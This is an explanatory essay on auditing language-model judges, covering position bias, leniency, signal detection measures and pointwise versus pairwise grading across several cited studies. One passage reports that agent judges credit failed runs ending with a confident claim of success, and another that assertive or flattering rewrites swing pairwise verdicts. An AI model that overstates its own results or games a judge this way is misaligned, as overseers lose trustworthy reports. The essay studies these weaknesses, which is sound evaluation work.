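An audit of a judge should count flips separately from declared ties and record the direction of each flip. Auditors shouldn't treat a fall in flips as proof of better judging. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, its consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with humans stayed about the same.

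## How can position effects inflate or hide apparent leniency?

A judge with a fixed standard can look lenient in one test and strict in another if the testers put the flawed answer in a different slot. A model with two parameters can show how large this distortion gets.

### The quality gap and the slot advantage

Suppose every pair has one sound answer and one flawed answer, and the judge must pick a winner. Let d be the quality gap as the judge perceives it, and b the advantage it gives to whichever answer comes first. Both are in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), so they simply add:

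log-odds that the flawed answer wins from the first slot = −d + b

log-odds that the flawed answer wins from the second slot = −d − b

Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form to rank models and traces it to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver on paired comparisons. *BayesJudge* also uses this model, with the terms renamed (d = 2θ and b = 2β).

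If d = 1 and the judge has no slot preference, the flawed answer wins 27% of the time. Here is what happens to that figure as the slot advantage grows:

| Slot advantage b | Flawed answer always first | Flawed answer always second | Half in each order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 31% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% | 39% |

The judge perceives the same difference between the answers in every row. With b = 1, a flawed answer that is always placed first wins half the time, so a tester may conclude that the judge can't recognise flaws at all. If the flawed answer is always placed second, the judge makes fewer than half as many mistakes as it would without a slot preference.

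Position bias can hide leniency even in a judge that doesn't notice the flaws at all (d = 0). If that judge gives the first slot an advantage of b = 2 and the sound answer always comes first, the flawed answer wins only 12% of the time. A judge with no slot preference would need a perceived gap of d = 2 to produce the same result.

Balancing the orders fixes only part of this. At b = 2, moving the flawed answer to the first slot adds 46 points to its win rate, while moving it to the second slot takes off only 22, because the rate was already low and can't fall below zero. The average is therefore 39%, compared with 27% without position bias. Balancing removes the slot's net advantage but still pulls the win rate towards 50%, which can make a judge look more lenient than it is.

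Averaging the log-odds instead of the win rates avoids the problem, because −d + b and −d − b average to exactly −d. To rank models, Cai and colleagues estimate a separate b for each judge and remove it.

*LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) proposed an earlier correction, which multiplies the first slot's odds by a constant chosen so that each slot wins half the time. With b = 1, the constant is e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and the corrected win rate for the flawed answer is again 27%. But this only works on a balanced set. If the sound answer always came first, the first slot should win more than half the time, and the correction would remove the effect of real quality differences along with the position bias.

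The size of b determines how much these effects matter. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) ran pairwise comparisons in both orders and found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often from the first slot than from the second. For evenly matched systems, this implies a b of about 0.17. With d = 1, a fixed layout would then give 30% or 24%, while a balanced one would give 27%, which is correct to the nearest point, so balancing is enough for such a judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a much stronger bias, with a b of about −4.7 on the news summaries in *BayesJudge*. With the same d, a balanced test would give 49% instead of 27%.

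### Layouts that cause the distortion

RewardBench always puts the better answer first. This layout shows up as a Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of zero for every judge. Norman and colleagues explain that the correct label is "first" on every pair, so the agreement expected by chance and the agreement observed both equal the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot. They had predicted that κ would stay below 0.05 on this benchmark. After they shuffled the order, it ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

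If one model's answer is always in the same slot, position bias can make a judge look lenient. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that, with ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat the weaker Alpaca-13B on 90% of questions when Vicuna's answer came second but on only 37.5% when it came first. If they had always listed Vicuna first, ChatGPT would have seemed far too generous to the weaker model. The difference was larger when Vicuna's opponent was ChatGPT itself, with Vicuna winning 82.5% of questions from the second slot and 2.5% from the first.

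This layout is common on leaderboards, where many candidates face one baseline. If every candidate comes first and the baseline second, then

log-odds that the candidate wins = candidate's quality − baseline's quality + b

Raising b by one has the same effect as lowering the baseline's quality by one, so no amount of data can distinguish the two. The candidates still rank correctly against each other, but they all look better against the baseline than they should. With b = 1, a candidate as good as the baseline wins 73% of the time. Someone who expected 50% would call the judge lenient, meaning that it gives credit too easily.

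Cai and colleagues prove what it takes to separate quality from position. The comparisons must contain a loop around which the slot terms don't cancel. Running one pair in both orders makes the shortest such loop, but it isn't the only kind. Suppose a judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. Adding the three log-odds cancels all the quality terms and leaves 3b, although no pair ran twice. A layout with a fixed baseline in a fixed slot has no loops at all. (The proof assumes that a judge has the same b on every pair. Some judges lean different ways on different pairs, and for them a loop of three would mix up three separate slot effects.)

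Anand compares the 8.6-point slot effect with the median improvement across 53 published win-rate comparisons, which was about 7 points. The slot effect could explain such a gain only if the two systems were in different slots. If both came first against the same baseline, most of the advantage cancels out. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that position alone shifted win rates by 4% to 30% among 11 judges that compared answers for safety, and that most of the judges consistently favoured one slot.

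Counting flips as ties, with half credit for each answer, can look like leniency even in a perfectly balanced test. With d = 1 and b = 2, the flawed answer wins in both orders on only 3.5% of pairs, but the verdict flips on 71%. The flawed answer's total credit is therefore 39%, nine-tenths of it from flips.

### Patterns that separate the causes

The paired verdicts contain more information than the win rate. If the two calls are independent, the four possible outcomes occur in these proportions:

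| Outcome | Proportional to |
|---|---|
| Sound answer wins in both orders | eᵈ |
| Flawed answer wins in both orders | e⁻ᵈ |
| First-first flip | eᵇ |
| Second-second flip | e⁻ᵇ |

Dividing each term by the sum of all four gives its share of pairs. The perceived gap alone determines how the stable preferences split, and the slot advantage alone determines how the flips split. Both can therefore be read off the counts:

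d = ½ ln(stable wins for the sound answer / stable wins for the flawed answer)

b = ½ ln(first-first flips / second-second flips)

*BayesJudge* provides a check on the second formula because it estimated position effects with a much fuller statistical model. For GPT-4o-mini, the flip counts give a b of −1.16 and the full model gives −1.14. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the estimates are −0.29 and −0.22. They differ more for Claude Haiku 4.5, at −3.3 and −4.7, but Haiku had only one first-first flip, so the ratio of its counts is very uncertain.

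A low standard, like chance, produces the two kinds of flip equally often, so an excess of one kind points to position.

Stable wins for the flawed answer point the other way. A uniform slot preference helps an answer in one order and hurts it by the same amount in the other, so it can't by itself make the same answer win twice. In fact it makes such wins rarer. With d = 1, the flawed answer wins in both orders on 7% of pairs when b = 0, 6% when b = 1 and 3.5% when b = 2. (The word "uniform" matters here. A judge that favoured whichever slot held the longer answer would choose the same answer twice, but that is really a preference for length.)

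But these wins don't prove leniency. Some happen by chance, like the 7% above, and in others the reference label may be wrong. The judge may also have noticed the flaw but been swayed by something superficial. In *Safer or Luckier?*, an apologetic opening shifted the win rate by more than 10% for five of the 11 judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Swapping the order wouldn't expose this effect, because the apology moves with the answer.

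A uniform slot preference alone can't explain why a judge calls a tie in both orders on a clearly unequal pair, since that preference pushes the judge towards naming a winner each time. Such ties mean that the judge didn't detect the quality gap, or detected it but set too high a bar for naming a winner. A model needs an extra term for ties to account for them properly.

The formulas for d and b also assume that every pair has the same gap and the same slot advantage. Real pairs vary, and most stable preferences come from clear pairs while most flips come from close ones. The values of d and b are therefore best treated as rough summaries of a set of pairs.

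### Why leniency can raise the flip rate

Leniency can increase flips, so we can't simply attribute flips to position bias and stable wrong wins to leniency. The gap d is the one in the judge's assessment, which may be much smaller than the real gap. A judge that misses flaws rates an unequal pair as close, and close pairs flip more.

Suppose a judge with b = 1 compares a pair on which a careful reader would perceive a gap of d = 3. If the judge's gap is also 3, it flips 13% of the time. If it misses most of the flaw and its gap is 1, it flips 50% of the time, and if it misses the flaw completely, 61%. The slot preference is the same in all three cases, so the extra flips come from the missed flaw. Leniency can therefore raise the flip rate, so a flip doesn't rule leniency out.

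This is an inference from the model, not an experimental result. The closest evidence comes from studies that varied how similar the answers were, such as the one by Feng and colleagues, in which every judge became less consistent on the closer pairs. Those studies changed the real gap between the answers, and none made a judge overlook flaws while keeping the answers the same.

Shi and colleagues calculated the gap between two answers from the judges' own win rates, so a small gap can't show whether the answers were equally good or the judge missed the difference.

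The flip rate alone can't distinguish these judges, all of which flip on exactly half of the pairs:

| Judge | d | b | Sound wins twice | Flawed wins twice | First-first flip | Second-second flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the flaws but follows the slot | 3 | 3 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| Partly misses the flaws, leans to a slot | 1 | 1 | 44% | 6% | 44% | 6% |
| Misses the flaws and guesses | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

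Position bias causes all of the flips for the judge in the top row and none of them for the judge in the bottom row. The two judges also differ in how often the flawed answer wins in both orders and in how their flips split between the two kinds, so these measures can tell them apart.

### A study of overrating

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) is a good case to try this on because Yu, Li and colleagues looked for leniency directly and ran every comparison in both orders. They studied relevance assessment, in which a judge decides how well a passage answers a search query. Researchers use these judgments to evaluate search engines.

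The queries and passages came from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a series of search evaluations. Human assessors had graded each passage from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The judges were four small open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B.

When the judges graded passages one at a time on the four-point scale, their labels were higher than the human ones for 45% to 67% of passages and lower for 5% to 12%. On average, the labels were 0.5 to 0.9 grades too high. Most of the errors were mild. The judges rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade, but they often called it marginally or moderately relevant. When the only options were "relevant" and "not relevant", they overrated 19% to 45% of passages and underrated 2% to 11%. They were almost as confident in their wrong labels as in their correct ones.

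Some of this lopsidedness would appear even without leniency. A passage that humans graded 0 can't be underrated, so if many passages are irrelevant, random errors will mostly be overratings.

Another experiment in the study gives stronger evidence. The researchers added one sentence to the beginning of passages that both the humans and the judge had labelled irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version added only the query. Another said that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appeared together as an example of word grouping. Neither sentence answers the question, but after the query was added, Gemma rated most of the passages perfectly relevant. Mistral and Qwen were much less affected, and Qwen also mostly kept its label at 0 with the word-grouping sentence. Each prompt held only one passage, so an advantage for the first or second answer can't explain the higher labels, which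 makes this leniency in the strict sense, at least for Gemma.

Length also affected the labels. Gemini-2.5-Flash rewrote passages to be shorter or longer and checked that they kept their meaning. All four judges gave the shorter versions lower labels, and longer versions tended to raise the labels of passages that had started out low. Switching between active and passive voice made almost no difference.

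For the pairwise test, the researchers sorted each query's passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable, and sampled 20 pairs per query for each combination of two groups. The judges had to pick a winner, so the only pairs the researchers scored as ties were flips, where a judge picked a different passage in each order.

The table gives the results as percentages of pairs. The last column, which is not from the study, gives the lowest rate of stable wrong wins that could accompany each flip rate if order had no effect.

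| Judge and year | Better passage wins twice | Flip | Worse passage wins twice | Minimum for a worse passage without slot effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2019 | 50.4 | 43.7 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| Llama, 2019 | 57.6 | 32.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| Mistral, 2019 | 56.5 | 35.6 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen, 2019 | 50.6 | 45.4 | 4.0 | 12.2 |
| Gemma, 2020 | 53.8 | 39.9 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Llama, 2020 | 60.0 | 23.8 | 10.2 | 1.9 |
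| Mistral, 2020 | 61.4 | 30.4 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen, 2020 | 54.4 | 41.5 | 4.0 | 8.6 |

The flip rates run from about 24% to 45%, but the low end is doubtful. Llama's three shares for 2020 add up to only 94%, while every other row adds up to 100%, so its flip rate may be about 30%. The judges flipped on nearly a third of pairs even when the researchers paired a best passage with an unacceptable one, which should be the easiest case.

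Yu and colleagues conclude that the judges fail to distinguish good passages from bad ones and treat them as equally relevant, but seldom rate the bad passage as better. On this reading, the flips are a form of overrating, because the worse passage gets as much credit as the better one.

### Did the judges miss the gap or follow the slot?

A judge that saw no difference in quality between two passages would still have had to pick a winner. If it guessed each time, its verdicts would flip between the two orders half the time, and the worse passage would win in both orders another quarter of the time. So if guessing explained all the flips, the worse passage would win in both orders at least half as often as verdicts flipped. It wins less often than that in every row of the table, so guessing between passages that look equal can't explain all the flips.

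The last column gives a more general test that also covers judges that detect part of the gap. If order has no effect and the judge picks the worse passage with probability p, it flips with probability 2p(1 − p), and the worse passage wins twice (a stable wrong win) with probability p². For a given flip rate, stable wrong wins are rarest when p is the same on every pair, so that case gives the minimum. Qwen has far fewer stable wrong wins than the minimum in both years. Gemma has well under the minimum in 2019 and slightly under it in 2020. Order must therefore have affected some of these two judges' verdicts. The counts for Llama and Mistral don't show whether order affected theirs.

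On about 75% of the flipped pairs, the judge gave its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders, even though the two choices contradicted each other. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of overconfidence, and they are right that it makes confidence useless for spotting errors. It also shows that position decided the verdict on most of the flipped pairs, and by a wide margin. A judge that saw no gap between the answers and had no slot preference would have a confidence of about 0.5 in both orders. A probability of 0.95 means log-odds of 2.94. For opposite answers to reach that level in the two orders, the slot advantage on that pair must be at least 2.94 plus the size of any gap the judge perceived.

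The confidence figures don't show how large a gap the judge perceived. A judge with d = 0 and b = 3 would flip confidently, and so would one with d = 2 and b = 5. The first judge failed to detect the gap, so the slot determined its verdict, much as Yu and colleagues suppose. The second detected the gap clearly, but the slot had a larger effect. Their finding that flips become more common on closer pairs doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it.

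Comparing the judges helps a little. Qwen flipped most in both years, and a strong slot preference explains this more naturally than a failure to recognise relevance. When grading passages alone, Qwen agreed best with the human labels, with a κ of 0.42 in 2019 and 0.34 in 2020 on the two-way scale, compared with 0.25 and 0.16 for Gemma. Norman and colleagues also found that this judge, Qwen 3 8B, was highly repeatable but strongly affected by order. Gemma flipped almost as often, but it was the worst of the four at grading alone and the most easily fooled by an added query, so it may well have missed many of the gaps in relevance and then followed the slot.

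Counting each flip as half a win would hide this difference. In 2019 the worse passage would get 26% to 28% of the credit from each of the four judges, even though it won in both orders on 10% of Llama's pairs and only 4% of Qwen's.

The study doesn't report how many flips went to each slot, which would show whether the judges shared a preference for one slot. The recorded probabilities could also show whether the judges detected a difference in quality. For each flipped pair, averaging the better passage's log-odds over the two orders cancels the slot advantage and leaves d. If the averages cluster around zero, the judges rated the passages as equal once position is removed. If the averages mostly favour the better passage, the judges detected the difference, and counting those flips as overrating mistakes position bias for leniency.

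## Which biases do pairwise and pointwise grading each reveal?

In the relevance study by Yu and colleagues, the judges overrated around half of the passages they graded one at a time, yet rarely chose the worse of two passages in both orders. Leniency can produce both results, because if a judge overrates every passage by the same amount, the better one still wins the comparison.

### Why an equal bonus cancels

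*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection theory to judges that accept or reject an answer. Psychologists use the theory to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint tone was present. It separates two things that an accuracy score combines: sensitivity (d′), which is how well the judge distinguishes sound answers from flawed ones, and the criterion (c), which is the judge's threshold for accepting an answer.

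Suppose a judge's scores out of ten average 7 for sound answers and 5 for flawed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The pass mark is 6. A second judge scores every answer one point higher.

| | No bonus | Bonus of one point |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers that pass | 84% | 98% |
| Flawed answers that pass | 16% | 50% |
| Pairs in which the sound answer scores higher | 92% | 92% |

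The one-point bonus triples the share of flawed answers that pass, but it doesn't change the pairwise comparison, because (x + 1) − (y + 1) = x − y. Lowering the pass mark from 6 to 5 would pass the same answers, so you can't tell from pass/fail verdicts alone whether a judge inflates its scores or sets its pass mark too low.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas for the two quantities. If H is the share of flawed answers that the judge rejects, and FA the share of sound answers that it wrongly rejects, then

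d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The judge without a bonus rejects 84% of flawed answers and 16% of sound ones, so the z values are 1 and −1, which gives d′ = 2 and c = 0. With the bonus, the rates are 50% and 2%, the z values are 0 and −2, and d′ is still 2 but c has risen to 1. A positive c means that the judge is reluctant to reject. (This d′ is on a different scale from the log-odds gap d used earlier.)

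Perception researchers have long relied on this cancellation. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* notes that they often consider a forced choice between two stimuli "criterion-free", unlike a yes-or-no question about one. But *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* points out that this holds only if the observer doesn't favour one of the two intervals. Otherwise, accuracy looks too high whenever the signal falls in the favoured interval. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* says that designs with one item can show criterion bias and forced-choice designs can show position bias. Pointwise and pairwise grading differ in the same way, since only pointwise grading has a pass mark and only pairwise grading has slots.

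*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a judge as a rater with a certain severity, but its statistical model of pairwise verdicts has no severity term, because severity would apply equally to both competing models and cancel out. The terms it does include are the two models' abilities, a position bias, and the judge's affinity for each model. Affinity stays in because the judge may favor one model over the other.

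A judge's criterion can move even when the answers stay the same. Chen and colleagues had five judges check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant claimed to have verified its choice. Overall, the judges rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations whatever the assistant claimed. But as the claims grew more detailed, one judge's rate of wrongly rejecting correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. The judges could evidently identify the errors, because 98% of their catches named the requirement that the recommendation violated. Their tolerance for doubt changed, although catch rates this close to 100% leave d′ poorly measured. A pairwise test would probably have missed the shift, since suspicion that falls equally on two recommendations cancels out, just as a bonus does.

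### When leniency does change a comparison

A leniency bonus cancels only if both answers get the same one. If the judge adds half a point to sound answers and two points to flawed ones, the gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 0.5, and the sound answer wins 64% of comparisons instead of 92%. In signal detection terms, the judge's sensitivity (d′) has fallen from 2 to 0.5. Pairwise grading can reveal this kind of leniency, although the judge's preference for one position may decide many of the pairs that now look close.

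A bonus also stops cancelling out at the top of the scale. If a judge adds four points on a scale that stops at 10, an answer that deserves a 5 gets a 9 and one that deserves a 7 gets a 10, so the gap between them shrinks from two points to one. With a bonus of five points, both get a 10. This matters when a developer ranks answers by their separate scores. A judge that sees both answers in one prompt doesn't have to place them on a scale first, so it may still pick the better one. It may also pick a winner for no good reason, as the judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* seem to have done with answers they scored almost equally.

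When both answers in a pair are bad, a strict judge and a lenient one should still make the same choice. If the answers deserve a 3 and a 4 and the pass mark is 6, both judges should choose the 4, because the prompt asks only which answer is better. The problem comes when the winner is then treated as acceptable, as happens in best-of-N selection whenever all the candidates are wrong. Adding a "both bad" option to the prompt lets the judge report that neither answer passes.

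### Leniency measured on single answers

An early estimate of leniency comes from Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in one of several papers titled *Judging the Judges*. Their judges marked answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect. The researchers assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P꜀ and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability P₊, which they called its leniency bias. For GPT-4 Turbo, P꜀ was 0.87 and P₊ was 0.69.

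Under the model, GPT-4 Turbo accepted (1 − 0.87) × 0.69, or about 9%, of wrong answers, not 69%. The same calculation gives 34% for Llama 2 70B and 26% for Mistral 7B. A judge that is too generous to every model can still put them in the right order. Mistral ranked the nine models it graded almost exactly as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

Jain and colleagues used a harder task, in which fourteen models judged feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback valid or invalid. Only about 7.5% of it was invalid, so a lenient judge can have high accuracy. A judge that accepts everything is 92.5% accurate, while one that accepts 96% of the valid feedback and rejects 25% of the invalid feedback is about 91% accurate.

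Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more invalid feedback than any other judge, but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback. Applying the formulas for d′ and c to the published rates shows what it gained:

| Judge | Invalid feedback rejected | Valid feedback rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge at 96% and 25% | 25.0% | 4.0% | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 16.2% | 1.07 | 0.45 |
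| Veto by any four of the 14 judges | 30.9% | 4.5% | 1.20 | 1.10 |

Gemini caught more than twice as many errors as the judge in the first row, with almost the same d′, so it was stricter but no better at telling good feedback from bad. The veto, which rejects feedback if at least four judges do, improved sensitivity slightly. A simple majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the judges were similarly lenient.

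Jain and colleagues also corrected for leniency without changing any verdicts. If g is the true share of valid feedback, a judge's acceptance rate should be

acceptance rate = g × (share of valid feedback accepted) + (1 − g) × (share of invalid feedback accepted)

Human labels for a few models show what shares of valid and invalid feedback a judge accepts. Solving for g, the share of feedback that is valid, then gives an estimate for a new model. For example, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback, 75% of invalid feedback and 94.4% overall implies that about 92.5% of the feedback is valid. Fitting all the judges and models together cut the largest error to 1.2%, but the method is fragile with a single lenient judge. The two shares in the example are only 21 points apart, so a one-point error in the overall acceptance rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the estimate. The correction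 also can't identify which pieces of feedback are invalid.

### Accepting tasks that agents didn't finish

Sun and colleagues also found that judges of software agents lean toward acceptance. Their benchmark contains 1,019 recorded runs, of which 57% failed. Accepting an incomplete task made up two-thirds of all errors and was the most common error for all 27 judges. Overall, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, far more than the 57% failure rate would explain. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one.

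A harder subset of 284 runs consists mostly of cases on which human annotators had disagreed. About 70% of these runs failed, often while looking like successes. Here are four of the judges, with d′ and c again calculated from the published rates:

| Judge | Accuracy | Failed runs caught | Successful runs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 30.2% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
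| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 45.5% | 9.3% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 58.1% | 64.6% | 57.0% | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.1 | 2.2 |

Sonnet and GPT-5 have nearly the same accuracy for different reasons. Sonnet separates successes from failures about as well as Opus (the difference between 1.0 and 1.2 is within the noise), but it is too lenient for a set with so many failures. GPT-5 barely separates them. A stricter standard could therefore raise Sonnet's accuracy considerably but would do little for GPT-5. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly everything.

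These values of d′ are approximate, because the formulas assume that the evidence is equally variable for both kinds of case. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well three language models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. Differences as large as the one between Sonnet and GPT-5 should remain if the spreads are unequal, but small ones may not.

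The judges' leniency seems to come from trusting the agent's own account. Removing the agents' written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts on average, while changing the screenshots altered only 5% to 7%. The screenshot changes had no more effect than chance, since rerunning the same judge on the same input at temperature 0.7 changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success therefore gets credit that a run admitting failure wouldn't. Comparing the failed run with a successful one probably wouldn't cancel this advantage, because it goes to the failed run in particular.

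Judges also rated how well the successful runs had gone. Sun and colleagues concluded that the judges could rank these runs better than they could score them, which would suggest a misplaced criterion, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on the ranking measure and 63.5% on the scoring measure, while a judge that gave every run the same rating would get 50% and about 42%. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5.5 did no worse at scoring than at ranking.

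### Judges that are too harsh

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 11 of 12 language-model judges were harsher than the human graders when scoring 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' averages ranged from 189 points below the human scores (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 above (Llama 3.3 70B). Yet all 12 judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation, like a pairwise comparison, doesn't change when a judge raises or lowers every score by the same amount.

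An offset does matter once there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Correcting its average error, using 100 essays with human scores, reduced wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%. The correction moved the criterion to a sensible place, and the remaining 26% of errors reflect how poorly the judge's scores tracked the human ones. (The human scores came from essay-correction websites and contain errors of their own.)

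A new version of a judge can also shift the criterion. Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. A school that changed versions between two years would see a large drop in its pupils' results even if their writing hadn't changed. Pairwise comparisons by either version would hide a uniform shift like this.

The offset varied across essays, though, from an average of 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth to 216 points below on the strongest. Part of this pattern comes from errors in the human scores, since the lowest-scored essays include some that the human grader marked too harshly, and the highest-scored include some marked too generously. To remove that effect, the study took American school essays with two human scores each, sorted them by one score and compared the judges with the other. The judges still compressed the scale on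 two of the four essay sets, but not on the third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth. Where compression occurs, it favours weak answers and narrows the score gap that decides a comparison.

### How irrelevant features affect each format

Pairwise grading doesn't require a pass mark, but it can make a judge more responsive to features that shouldn't affect the grade. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this with three features: a more assertive tone, longer, more elaborate wording, and flattery. Their judges were two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

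The researchers first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred. They then had another model, o3-mini, add one of the features to the losing answer without changing its facts, and counted how often the rewritten answer won. For pointwise grading, the judge scored each answer alone from 1 to 7, and the answer with the higher score won.

| Judge | Preference changed, pointwise | Preference changed, pairwise | Ties on matched answers, pointwise | Ties on matched answers, pairwise |
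|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, the added features changed 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of pointwise ones. The three features had similar effects, and the larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

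These changes aren't position flips, because the judges saw every pair in both orders and the researchers combined the probabilities of the verdicts before deciding which answer had won. An order swap wouldn't have exposed the problem. o3-mini may also have improved the text in other ways while rewriting it, which could account for some of the changes. Rewriting the same answers in a neutral style would show how many changes come from rewriting alone.

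The tie rates come from a second test, in which the judges had to assess only whether each answer followed the same three formatting instructions. Simple code checked that both answers did, so a tie was the correct verdict. In pointwise grading, 85% to 93% of the pairs tied, compared with only 2% to 7% in pairwise grading, where the judges tended to prefer the answer with the added feature.

Part of that difference comes from how the study defined a pairwise tie, which required the judge to choose the tie option. Suppose a judge gives the first slot a probability of about 90% in both orders. Averaging the two runs leaves the answers almost level, but the tie option still has a very low probability, so whichever answer is a fraction ahead wins. Scoring rules that enter flips as ties would call this pair a tie. The low rates therefore show that the judges seldom declared the answers equal,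 without showing that they had a firm preference each time. (The researchers left out GPT models partly because of their strong position bias, and because they couldn't get the probabilities needed to combine the orders.)

Tripathi and colleagues also manipulated a ranking by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and having the judges evaluate them again. Models at the bottom climbed considerably in the pairwise ranking but moved much less in the pointwise one. Someone who saw only the pairwise result could easily conclude that the judge was lenient towards weak models, when it was rewarding their assertive tone.

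### Is pointwise grading robust or just coarse?

A score may stay the same when an answer's tone changes because the judge ignored the tone, or because the scale is too coarse to register a small change. Suppose one answer deserves 5.3 and the other 5.1, and an assertive rewrite adds 0.3 to the second. In a direct comparison, the second answer now wins by 5.4 to 5.3. If the judge instead scores each answer separately in whole numbers, both get a 5 before and after the rewrite, so the same bias goes undetected.

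Rounding probably affected this study's results. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the seven possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Such averages would almost never be identical for two different texts, so tie rates of around 90% suggest that the researchers rounded them before comparing. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark on how prompt wording affects judges, warns more generally that a judge with a narrow range of outputs gives consistent answers more often, so one that outputs "yes" for nearly everything will look very robust.

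Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence that pointwise grading was more robust. It paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Without added assertiveness, the two largest judges usually identified the better answer in both formats, especially when the other had broken several instructions. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, above all when it had broken only one or two instructions, but hardly changed pointwise accuracy. The pointwise scores usually reflected the broken instructions, so a scale too coarse to register anything can't explain this stability.

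That result applies to instructions that are easy to check one by one. On less clear-cut tasks, separate scores can lose information. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and also compare them directly, on a selected set of 7,000 pairs. On 3,662 pairs the scores tied even though one answer was better by the study's reference standard. In the direct comparison, GPT-5 named a winner on 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It could therefore detect most of these differences, but its scores didn't reflect them even with 101 possible values.

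Sometimes comparison only appears to recover lost information. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing research papers agreed better with human scores than rating them separately, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers recalibrated the ratings. The separate ratings had ordered the papers equally well but put them at the wrong points on the scale. A new cut-off can fix this kind of criterion problem, but it can't separate two answers with the same score.

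### Order effects without a second answer

Asking the judge for scores doesn't remove position bias if both answers are still in the prompt. In Mazur's story test, coming first added 0.27 points to a story's rating. Grading each answer alone removes this bias, but the prompt may contain other lists whose order matters.

A rubric often lists a description of each possible score, usually from 1 to 5. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested whether judges favour a description because of its place in that list. Six open models graded answers, stories and summaries using ten orders of the list, which together put every score in every place equally often. A judge that ignored the order would choose each place 20% of the time. On the summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 27.8% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-120B chose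 each place close to 20% of the time.

This bias can pass for leniency. If the rubric runs from 1 to 5, a judge that favours the last place will give too many fives. If someone reverses the list, the same judge will give too many ones and look harsh. To separate the two causes, the study modelled the appeal of each score as a sum:

appeal = fit to the answer + general preference for that score + advantage of its place

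When the list of scores has a fixed order, the 5 is always in the same position, so a judge's preference for the score 5 can't be separated from a preference for that position. Shuffling the list separates the two, just as swapping two answers separates the effect of their content from that of their position. A score's position in the list made a significant difference in 23 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

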